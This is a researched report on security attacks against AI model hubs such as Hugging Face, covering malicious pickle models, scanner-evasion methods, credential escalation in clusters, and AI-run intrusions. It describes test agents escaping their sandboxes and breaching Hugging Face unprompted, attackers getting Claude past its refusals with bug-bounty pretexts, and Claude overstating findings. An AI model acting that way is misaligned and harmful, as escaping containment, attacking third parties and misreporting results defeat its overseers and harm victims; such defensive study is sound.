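# Model-hosting platforms as targets of cyber-attack, and how a breach by AI agents differs from an ordinary intrusion

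## What a model hub is and why it runs strangers' files

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take many actions toward a goal. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking ability in a closed environment, and no person directed the break-in. Roughly 700 agents found a way to coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They got in by uploading datasets that Hugging Face's own programs opened.

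Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, a public platform where people upload, share and download AI models, datasets and small applications. A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produced. Datasets are the text, images, recordings or measurements that people use to train and test models. The applications, called Spaces, let visitors try a model in the browser. All three are stored in repositories, folders that keep a history of every change and can hold any kind of file.

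Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* currently lists more than three million models, one million datasets and two million Spaces. The company's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), gives the same totals for models and datasets but only 1.5 million Spaces, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The lower figure is safer because it is close to the 1.44 million that the analyst firm theCUBE Research gives for August. The autumn report also counts about two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or some 6,500 a day, which is far too many for any staff to review by hand.

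Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, took 49.6% of all downloads. In summer figures cited by theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads ever, compared with about half in the spring report. The two counts probably use different methods, but nobody doubts that downloads are highly concentrated. Users of the popular models include large companies, and over 30% of the Fortune 500 keep verified accounts on the site, which had 13 million users in 2025. Build systems do much of the downloading automatically, fetching a model every time they run without anyone looking at the file.

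Because of this concentration, a harmful model uploaded under a new name will most likely reach almost no one. To reach many people, an attacker has to imitate a well-known name or take over a popular account. An attacker targeting the hub itself doesn't need popularity, because the hub's programs open even datasets that no visitor has ever looked at.

### From upload to preview page

To share a table of 50,000 product reviews, a user only has to create a dataset repository and upload the table with a short description file. At the top of the description, she can add settings that specify which files the hub displays and which "split" each belongs to, such as the part of the data used for training or the part held back for testing.

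Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure* describes what happens next. The hub adds jobs to a queue, which is a list in a database. Programs on the hub's own servers, called dataset workers, take jobs off the list and open the uploaded datasets to preview, convert or index them. One job lists the splits and creates further jobs for each. Another reads the first 100 rows of a split. A third downloads the data and converts it to Parquet, a format that stores tables column by column so they are quick to search. The workers store their results in a second database, the cache.

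When a visitor opens the dataset's page, the site shows the stored result as a table. According to Hugging Face's *Data Studio*, the visitor can page through the rows 100 at a time, see a small graph of the values in each column, search the text, or run database queries. For very large datasets, the conversion covers only the first five gigabytes. A bot leaves a note in the repository to tell the owner when the conversion is done.

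The worker opens the file before any visitor asks to see it, whether or not one ever will, because opening and converting a large dataset on request would keep people waiting. Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation* calls this automatic conversion, which covers all the datasets on the hub, the main feature of the system. A stranger with a free account can therefore choose a file, have a machine inside Hugging Face read it, and then see on the preview page what the machine read. The feature is meant to let the public supply the input and see the output, and that also makes it attractive to an intruder.

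A Space, by contrast, is openly a program. The uploader can supply any Python application, or a whole packaged computing environment, and the hub runs it. Everyone involved knows that strangers' code will run there, so engineers can plan for it. A dataset worker is meant only to read data, and it is easy to forget that reading data can also mean running a stranger's code.

### How a data file can run code

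A file does nothing until a program opens it. What happens then depends on the file's format, including how much freedom it gives whoever wrote the file.

Some file formats can contain code. Python, the language used for most AI software, has a built-in format for saving objects called pickle. A pickle file holds a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object, which can include calls to functions, and loading the file carries out those steps. For years this was the ordinary way to save a model's weights, so anyone who downloaded and loaded a model also ran whatever code the uploader had put in it, and malicious uploads in earlier years exploited this. Hugging Face developed a replacement, Safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of their layout, with no place for instructions. Dynamic Business describes it as the industry standard, though many older pickle files are still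 around. Datasets can also carry code in a loading script, a small program that fetches and arranges the data when someone opens the dataset.

Other formats contain no code but can point to other files. HDF5, which scientists use for large arrays of measurements, lets a file record only the location of raw values stored elsewhere on the disk. This saves a laboratory from copying a huge file that an instrument has already written. On a hub, the location an uploader records refers to the dataset worker's disk. Unless its developers have blocked this, the worker reads whatever is there and treats it as rows of data, using permissions that the uploader does not have. No foreign code has to run for this to happen, and the files the worker can reach may include its own source code and its start-up settings. Those settings often contain passwords. The July agents used a flaw of this type before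 they had managed to run any code.

Uploaded files can also contain templates. A template is text with gaps that a program called a template engine fills in. Jinja2, the usual engine in Python, accepts expressions in the gaps as well as simple names, and it evaluates them. An expression can start from an ordinary value and reach the Python functions behind it, and through them the operating system's commands. This is harmless when the programmer writes the template, but if the template comes from a settings field in a stranger's upload, the stranger can run code on the server.

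Engineers knew about this danger well before July. The security blog trackr.live notes in *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* that Transformers, Hugging Face's own library for running models, evaluates the templates that come with models in a restricted mode of Jinja2 to stop them from reaching anything dangerous. SGLang, another program for running models, lacked this restriction and was vulnerable as a result. The July agents discovered that Hugging Face's dataset workers lacked it too.

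Chizhik (2026) observes in *Hugging Face Hacked* that both of the July flaws began as convenience features. He concludes that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment, and needs the same controls as for a machine that automatically builds and tests contributors' code. This seems right, because a worker relies on many libraries to read many formats, and no one at the hub can know everything each library will do with a carefully made file. It is safer to assume that one of them will eventually run code from such a file, and to limit what that code can reach.

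For model weights, a hub could almost manage with only formats that cannot do any of this, because weights are just numbers. Datasets are harder to restrict because they come from many fields, which store data in different ways. Hugging Face counted almost 27,000 robotics datasets in 2025, more than in any other category, and robot recordings are structured very differently from a table of reviews. A hub that refused unusual formats would be less useful.

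Model hubs open strangers' files on their own servers, as do photo sites that make thumbnails and services that convert documents. Hubs differ in handling a wider range of formats and in having a community long used to files that carry their own code. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's first account of the July intrusion, therefore overstates the difference when it describes AI platforms as "uniquely exposed" in their data-processing pipelines.

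### What an attacker can go after

Attacks on a hub have three kinds of victim, and a defence that protects one may do nothing for the others.

The most obvious victims of a harmful upload are the people who download it. In this kind of attack, the hub passes the file along without running it, so the hub's own machines are not in danger. The file runs later, on a researcher's computer or inside a company that builds on the model. Scanning uploads for malware helps protect these users, as do formats like Safetensors.

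An attacker may instead want accounts, and especially access tokens. A token is a secret string that lets a program act as a user or a service without a password, and whoever holds it has the rights that go with it. A read-only token lets an attacker copy a company's private models, while one that permits writing also lets the attacker reach downloaders by replacing files under a name they trust. Stealing a token may take no skill, because people leave them in scripts and notebooks that they then publish. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the July incident that one agent found 14 user credentials in a single public dataset on Hugging Face and confirmed that the accounts had permission to write.

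The hub's own servers are the most valuable target. A dataset worker holds the hub's credentials, not a user's, because it has to fetch uploads and store results. It also runs in a cluster, a group of servers managed as one. Hugging Face manages its clusters with Kubernetes, software that starts programs on whichever machine has room and restarts them when they fail. The worker opening a stranger's file may therefore share a machine with more important programs, and a credential with broad rights over the cluster is more useful to an intruder than control of any one server. An intruder with enough access could in principle alter the models that everyone downloads. Hugging Face reported no evidence of such tampering in July.

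An attacker can use one kind of target to reach another. With a stolen user token, they can publish a dataset, use it to attack a worker, and then use the worker's credentials to get into systems that no user's token could open.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security engineers divide a typical intrusion into stages, and the order has changed little over the years. The first stage is entry, when intruders get a login or get a program on the victim's network to run their code. They can use stolen credentials or a known flaw that the victim has not yet fixed. The most valuable means of entry is a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix because the maker does not yet know about it.

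An intruder usually gains little from entry alone. They control one program with narrow rights, perhaps inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the code or agent in it away from other systems. OpenAI also kept its test agents in sandboxes, so in July the agents had to escape one before they could break into the hub. The intruder next needs a command channel, a route for sending instructions to the compromised machine and getting the results back. Intruders like to hide this channel in traffic that looks ordinary, such as visits to a popular website.

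The intruder next seeks higher privileges, trying to get from the rights of a single program to those of the machine's administrator, who can read every file and every other program's secrets. With those secrets the intruder can begin lateral movement, which is the spread from the first compromised machine to others inside the same organisation. This step often needs no further software flaw, since the intruder can log in to the next machine with a valid credential, as its owner would. The last stage is theft, though some intruders destroy data or hold it to ransom instead.

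The July intrusion followed this pattern. Hugging Face's engineers called it "a standard escalation shape" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The security company Elastic called the path familiar and said its existing detection rules already watched for such behaviour, though as a vendor it has an obvious interest in saying so. SANS Internet Storm Center, a more neutral source, took a similar view in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which said that the intrusion relied mostly on exposed service credentials and that the operator's speed and autonomy were new.

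Speed and autonomy matter because much defensive planning rests on the mostly unstated assumption that a person with limited time and attention chooses each step of an attack. A human intruder has to read the output of one command before deciding on the next. Dead ends take hours, and most people give up on an unpromising route after a few of them. Defenders count on this when they put several imperfect barriers in a row, expecting each to use up some of the intruder's time and somebody to read an alert before the intruder gets past the last one. They also leave an obscure internal service unrepaired for a month because they can hardly imagine anyone taking the trouble to find it.

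The economics of cyber-attack already favoured human attackers, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber-attack, because a defender has to pay to protect everything while an attacker can pick out one part. But human attackers lacked the time to try every part. Agents relax that limit even if they are no cleverer than a person. The essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, argues more generally that an agent has to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication to be useful to an attacker. In July most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered led nowhere, Fortune (2026) reported. A person who failed that often would have stopped. Hugging Face said that agents can test many more paths, replace a failed one much faster, and leave defenders with far more evidence to interpret.

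The SANS centre nevertheless holds that the remedies stay the same: giving each program as few rights as possible, making credentials expire quickly, and watching for machine accounts that behave oddly. That is true of measures that make a step impossible, since an expired credential is as useless to an agent as to a person. It is much less true of measures that only make a step slow or tedious, as many barriers inside an ordinary company network do.

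## Attacks by people on model hubs, 2023 to mid-2026

Before July 2026, most people who attacked through a model hub targeted its users. They uploaded a harmful file under an attractive name and waited for someone to open it. Attacks on accounts and on the hub's servers were rarer, and much of the evidence comes from security researchers who tried such attacks and reported the results.

### Models that run code on loading

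Most of the harmful files were pickle models. Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025) that most steps in a pickle file do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. A few fetch a function by name from any installed library and call it with arguments supplied by the file. Legitimate models need this because often only a library's own functions can rebuild its objects. But Python will also fetch a function that passes a command to the operating system. Programmers have publicly warned about this since 2011.

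An attacker therefore does not need to find a flaw. They can take a working model, add a step and upload the result. The added step often opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. Because the victim's machine makes the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a model of this kind that appeared on Hugging Face in late March 2026. It posed as a version of the language model Qwen2 and should have come with about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the hub's scanners flagged it in that time. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

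### How common malicious models are

Ali and Case found that model by running uploads in isolation and recording what each one did to the computer. They confirmed that 41 of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 were malicious. They found none among 30,000 models from ModelScope, a Chinese hub, or 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site. They kept their system running on Hugging Face until 19 August and caught another 105 malicious models.

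*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar search through repositories last updated in 2025. Ali and Case also cite a 2024 scan by Zhao and colleagues.

| Search on Hugging Face | Models examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, cited by Ali and Case | over 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
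| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, up to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The rate seems to rise, but the searches differ too much to establish that. The one for 2025, for example, covered only files for PyTorch and Keras, two popular AI libraries, and monitored them only while they loaded. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face and covers a year in which 1.4 million new models appeared there. JFrog sells tools for storing and checking software, so it benefits from alarm, but its figure is in the same range as the others.

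"Malicious" here covers any model that runs code a model should not run, and many of these files are demonstrations. When Ali and Case ran 84 malicious models from a collection that Kellas and colleagues had put together, 16 only printed a message, and others only wrote a file with a name like "YOUAREHACKED.txt". Of the 146 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in 2026, they describe just four as real-world malware. Two of those opened reverse shells, one of them after collecting credentials, and another sent details of the victim's machine to outside servers. There may well have been more, since their method misses programs that hide their malicious behavior while being observed.

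A person who downloads a model at random runs very little risk. The danger comes from the few malicious uploads that many people download.

### The fake Privacy Filter

Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes Hugging Face accounts registered under names similar or identical to those of known organisations so that people would trust their models. In the best-documented case, in May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found that a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter.

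According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to the real documentation. Their only change was to tell users to run a script from the repository. The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. Meanwhile, it fetched its real instructions from a public text-sharing site, where the attackers could change them at any time without touching the repository.

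On Windows, the script then downloaded another program that asked for administrator rights and exempted the final malware from Microsoft's antivirus checks. That malware took screenshots and stole browsers' saved passwords and login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, keys for remote servers and tokens for the chat service Discord. A stolen cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or the second login step, which is why HiddenLayer told victims to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it. On Mac and Linux, the script failed silently.

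The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns, one of which was a first and last name followed by three digits.

Download counts are easy to inflate because they record requests for files. A script can raise the count by requesting the same file repeatedly, and legitimate automated traffic also adds to it. Ali and Case caught another malicious model within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads, and 126 people are unlikely to have found it by then. The figure of 244,000 is therefore almost no guide to how many people ran the fake Privacy Filter, and HiddenLayer did not estimate the number of victims.

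HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April under names that resembled those of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. One of the servers involved had also distributed malware linked to a campaign on npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer thinks the campaigns may be connected. If so, criminals who already targeted other software sites had started targeting a model hub too.

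### Leaked tokens and abandoned names

An attacker with a stolen access token that allows writing does not need to fake popularity. Deleting an accidentally published token from a repository does not help much, because the repository keeps its old versions.

JFrog counted 25,229 exposed secrets in public software registries, 64% more than a year earlier, according to a summary of its report by SiliconANGLE (2025). About 6,800 of them (27%) were still active. The count includes secrets of every kind, so it is unclear how many gave access to accounts on a model hub. In its 2026 report, JFrog found that only 28% of the organisations it surveyed actively used tools for detecting secrets.

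An attacker can sometimes take over a trusted name without a token. Programs fetch models from Hugging Face by owner name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when an owner deleted their account, anyone could register the same owner name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Programs that still requested the original would then receive the replacement.

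If the owner deletes the account, those programs stop working for a while and somebody may notice. The danger is greater if the owner transfers the model to another organisation before deleting the account, for instance after a company merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody has a reason to update their code. Once a stranger registers the old name, the stranger's model replaces the redirect, and users see no interruption.

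Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two large cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, they found several models whose owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container it ran in, a dedicated environment with limited reach. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners' accounts are gone and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects, which have no such check.

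### Reaching the hub's own systems

In April 2024 the cloud-security company Wiz published two ways of getting from an ordinary upload into systems that Hugging Face's customers shared.

In one attack, the researchers copied GPT-2, a small, old language model, altered it so that loading it would run their code, and uploaded it privately. They then requested a prediction from it through the Inference API, a Hugging Face service that runs hosted models, and the service loaded the model and ran their code. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and marked the dangerous ones, but it would still run those because so many users depended on the format.

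The researchers now controlled one program in a Kubernetes cluster on Amazon's cloud. From there they could reach a service that gives each server its own credentials. A hosted model doesn't need that service, but nobody had blocked access to it. With the server's credentials and the cluster's name, the researchers could get a token with the rights of a whole machine in the cluster. After a few wrong guesses at the name, they found it in the labels on the company's servers, which the same credentials let them look up. The token let them read secrets in the cluster, and Wiz concluded that an attacker could have gone on to reach other customers' private models.

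The other route went through Spaces, the applications that users host on the hub. A running Space was well isolated, so the researchers put their code in the instructions for building one. The build machine could connect to an internal store of packaged applications that also served other customers. The researchers could read and overwrite everything in that store, which would have let an attacker insert code into another customer's application.

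Both routes relied on configuration mistakes, and neither needed a zero-day. The mistake involving server credentials was so familiar that Wiz had already used it in a public hacking exercise. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues, and it adopted Wiz's products to look for similar ones.

On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face reported in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that there had been unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, the passwords and keys that owners store with an application so that it can use other services. The company suspected that the intruders had seen some of them. The notice did not identify the intruders or explain how they had got in. Hugging Face revoked tokens it found among the affected secrets, hired outside investigators, and informed the police and data-protection authorities.

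Hugging Face also abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which had made it hard to trace who did what, and made "fine-grained" tokens the default. The owner of a fine-grained token chooses exactly what it permits, so a thief can do less with a stolen one. The company also improved its search for leaked tokens so that it could cancel them before anyone used them.

### Safer formats

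Hugging Face had released Safetensors, its replacement for pickle, in September 2022. The format prevents attacks in which loading a model runs code, and independent security audits have supported it. It does not protect a user who runs a script from the same repository, as people were asked to do with the fake Privacy Filter.

Pickle is now uncommon in new models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues had found pickle in 44.9% of repositories with similar numbers of downloads, but they included repositories of any age and went by file names alone. The gap therefore reflects the number of old models still in use as well as a change of habit. Some new models still use pickle, including an OpenAI model with 7.2 million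 downloads a month.

The older pickle format remains popular. Kellas and colleagues found that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from about 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. That total overstates pickle use, because about 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads came from repositories that also offered a Safetensors version, and the count doesn't separate the two formats. Repositories with only pickle models still had over 400 million downloads a month.

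PyTorch's developers instead tried to make pickle itself safer. Their "weights-only" loader, the default since version 2.6, blocks any function that isn't on a short approved list. This works well except when a legitimate model needs an unlisted function. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 15.4% contained at least one model the loader would reject. Flair, a text-analysis library, turns the protection off so that its own models will load, possibly without its users ever knowing.

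Datasets had a similar problem with loading scripts. Hugging Face first required the user's explicit permission to run one, and later dropped support for them from its datasets library. This removed the simplest way to put code in a dataset, but it did not fix the flaws in Hugging Face's own programs that the AI agents exploited in July.

### Scanners and how attackers evade them

Hubs rely on scanners to check the pickle files that remain. A scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for the names of functions that could do harm. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the results on the model's page.

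To evade scanners, attackers can replace a well-known dangerous function with one of the many obscure functions in Python and its libraries that have the same effect. They can pack the file in a way that the AI library can open but the scanner cannot, as the uploader of the fake Qwen2 model did. Or they can damage the file slightly, so that the scanner stops reading it but the library continues. Qin and colleagues found that a file can also alter an internal Python table as it loads, so that a harmless-looking code number later stands for a dangerous function whose name a scanner would have recognised.

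Ali and Case tested four scanners on 29 published evasions, and none caught them all. The scanners are also free to download, so an attacker can keep adjusting a file until it passes and then upload it. On the 41 malicious models from spring 2026, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56%, and the best of the four caught 93%. The 41 are the models that Ali and Case's own system had found, so the scanners' rates on other malicious models may differ. When they ran the scanners on 10,000 models and checked every alarm by hand, they confirmed eight malicious models, three of which their own system had missed.

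False alarms are the bigger everyday problem. The same check produced 565 alarms, flagging about 70 harmless models for every harmful one. Qin and colleagues manually examined all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, whose files rebuild the model with a general-purpose function that attackers also use. Hugging Face had marked a further 2,998 files "caution", about a third of those with a scan result, and people who see a warning on that many of the pickle models they open will soon stop reading it.

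Running a model in isolation, as Ali and Case do, avoids most false alarms because the model has to do something harmful to trigger an alarm. A single copy of their system can check around 4,900 models a day, more than the 3,800 or so new ones that appeared on Hugging Face on an average day in 2025. However, malware can check whether it is being monitored and, if so, avoid doing anything harmful. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* found no evidence of model files that did this, but the password stealer behind the fake Privacy Filter checked for several kinds of virtual machine and for common analysis tools. Attackers who use model hubs already have the technique, and putting it in a model file should not be difficult.

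### What the attackers wanted and how much they did by hand

When the motive is clear, it is usually money. The fake Privacy Filter targeted passwords and cryptocurrency, which thieves can use or sell no matter who the victim is. The motive behind the reverse shells is harder to determine, because an attacker can use access to a machine in many ways. Nobody has published what the May 2024 intruders did with the secrets they may have seen. The researchers wanted to prove that an attack was possible, and stopped once they had done so.

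These attackers automated much of their work. The stealer collected data from eight kinds of source at once and sent it back without anyone operating it, and a program almost certainly generated the names of the accounts that praised it. But its developers had decided in advance what the stealer would take and where it would look, and it followed the same routine on every machine. If a victim's computer held the keys to a company's servers, the stealer could copy them, but a person had to recognise their value and work out how to use them.

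According to Wiz's account, its researchers worked through a written list of common mistakes in Amazon's clusters, trying things and reading the results. They guessed wrong about the cluster's name, and in Spaces they explored an environment "for a while" before deciding it was too restricted and trying the build process instead. Criminals with a reverse shell work in much the same way, because someone has to type commands for the connection to be of any use.

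## What AI could do in intrusions before July 2026

By 2025, some intruders had begun using AI models to run commands they would otherwise have typed themselves. The best-documented cases show how much of an intrusion a model could carry out and which decisions people still made, though none of these cases involved model hubs.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, an agent built on its AI model Claude, to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. It went after about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

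A person began each attack by giving the group's software a target. The software then split the job into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. The operators pretended to work for security firms that were testing defences, and each task looked harmless by itself. Claude mapped the victim's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected credentials, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used existing free security tools.

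The operators kept three decisions for themselves: whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and what data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. Anthropic could see the group's requests to Claude, so it knew the group was using AI and had to infer only how closely people were supervising it. At the peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second, too many for anyone to follow. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a reader. This is good evidence that nobody was checking each step.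 But Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at the percentage, and Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much control people had, since choosing the victim is the most important decision and may take a person only ten minutes.

Claude often overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is smaller when the target's response shows whether a finding is correct, as when an invented password fails at login.

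### The breaches in Mexico

In February 2026 the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that 150 gigabytes of data were stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit later reported that the activity involved nine agencies and lasted from December 2025 to February 2026.

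Gambit had stronger evidence of AI use than most investigators get. While searching online for traces of recent attacks, its researchers found the intruder's conversations with Claude in publicly accessible material. They also recovered many of the intruder's files. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

The intruder told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward that organisations offer for reporting flaws. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that a legitimate tester would need to document their actions. The intruder then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed written plan, which worked. Claude still refused some later requests, but it went on to run thousands of commands on government networks.

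When Claude got stuck, the intruder turned to OpenAI's models. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attempts it identified, but Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish, so at least some requests must have succeeded.

This intruder was more involved than the operators in the espionage campaign, but still took advice on where to go next. They asked Claude which other systems might hold government identities, and the AI-written reports recommended internal targets and the credentials to use on them. At the water utility in Monterrey, the intruder asked Claude to survey the office network. Claude picked out a server connecting that network to the industrial control systems, although the intruder had shown no earlier interest in those. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and tried lists of likely passwords, but none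 worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems, and judged that Claude had applied well-known techniques quickly but invented none.

The extent of the breaches is less certain than the role of AI in them. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings, so it had a reason to seek attention. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Gambit also found that the intruder had hacked into several of the organisations manually.

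Other investigators have had much less evidence. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, studied an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in which the attackers ran a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the last. Unit 42 considers this consistent with help from a language model, but people also write scripts by trial and error. Unit 42 also found a chat program for AI models on the attackers' server, which is stronger evidence that they used one.

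### Intrusions run by an agent

On 10 May 2026 the cloud-security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion that it attributed to an AI agent. The intruder entered through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python in a browser, and found two cloud credentials on the machine. Those gave access to a key for another server. The intruder used that server to copy an internal database in eight sessions lasting under two minutes in total.

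Sysdig had no conversations to read and had to judge from the commands. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives four reasons for thinking that an agent composed them during the attack:

- The intruder picked out the tables most likely to hold credentials, although nothing on the server identified the application that used the database.
- A note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among commands that were arriving in quick succession from six internet addresses.
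- The commands put separators between results and cut long output short, which helps a program that has to read the results but is of little use to a person.
- Passwords and file names from one result turned up in the next command.

The first reason is weaker than Clark suggests. The intruder requested a list of the tables eight seconds before opening one, and may have got the names from that list. But something still had to read the list and choose a table within those eight seconds. Clark accepts that a well-made script could show any one of the formatting habits. The case rests on all the signs appearing together, and it is strong for those two minutes.

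The evidence that an AI agent acted is weaker for the rest of the attack. Clark puts the whole intrusion at under an hour, but the times he lists span about 69 minutes, including a 48-minute gap between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials. In July, Clark's colleague Morin wrote in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (2026) that human decisions leave breaks in an attack's timeline, whereas an agent doesn't pause. By that test, a person could easily have stepped in during those 48 minutes. Morin nevertheless describes the whole intrusion as one that no human led. Clark more cautiously places the agent only in the phase after the initial break-in.

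Sysdig called a late-June attack the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end, and named the operator JADEPUFFER. The agent got in through a year-old flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and collected credentials. On a second server it encrypted more than 1,300 configuration entries and left a ransom demand. When a login failed, it found the cause and sent corrected code within 31 seconds. CyberScoop noted, however, that the agent did not carry out every step, and Morin wrote that a human had pointed it at a target.

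### ExploitGym

The Mexican and Sysdig cases show that an agent can accomplish a lot with known flaws and poorly protected credentials. They provide less evidence about whether it can do the harder work of building an attack from a newly reported flaw. To turn a crash caused by a malformed file into an attack, for example, an intruder has to work out how to control what the program does as it fails, which is sometimes impossible.

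*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to measure this skill. Its 898 tasks use real flaws that developers have since fixed. 520 tasks involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 involve the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

For each task, the agent gets a program's source code, a working copy of the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't get the developers' fix, which would reveal the exact cause. It has to turn the input into an attack that runs unauthorised code on a separate target machine, where a secret string called a flag is stored. The agent can attack the target repeatedly and reset it after a failure. It can download software packages from approved sources, but the researchers blocked the rest of the internet, partly to stop agents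 searching for answers.

An attempt counts as a success only if the agent submits the correct flag and a second AI agent, after reading the record of the attempt, finds that the attack used the intended flaw. In the main test, each agent had one attempt and two hours per task, with standard defences turned off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes with defences on |
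|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The defences, such as placing a program's code and data at unpredictable locations in memory, stopped most of the attacks but not all. The comparison between the top two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, is approximate because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions and its attempts were assessed by one AI judge instead of two. In a check against human reviewers, the judge used for Mythos Preview wrongly accepted two of 58 attempts, and the other judge made no errors.

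Some captured flags did not count as successes because the agent had not used the intended flaw. This happened 90 times with GPT-5.5 and 69 times with Mythos Preview. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In rarer cases, it decided that the assigned flaw could not lead to an attack and searched the program for another. The agents may have seen some of these other flaws in training, since the programs were old versions. Even so, an agent that looks for another way to the flag after reaching a dead end is doing more than its instructions describe.

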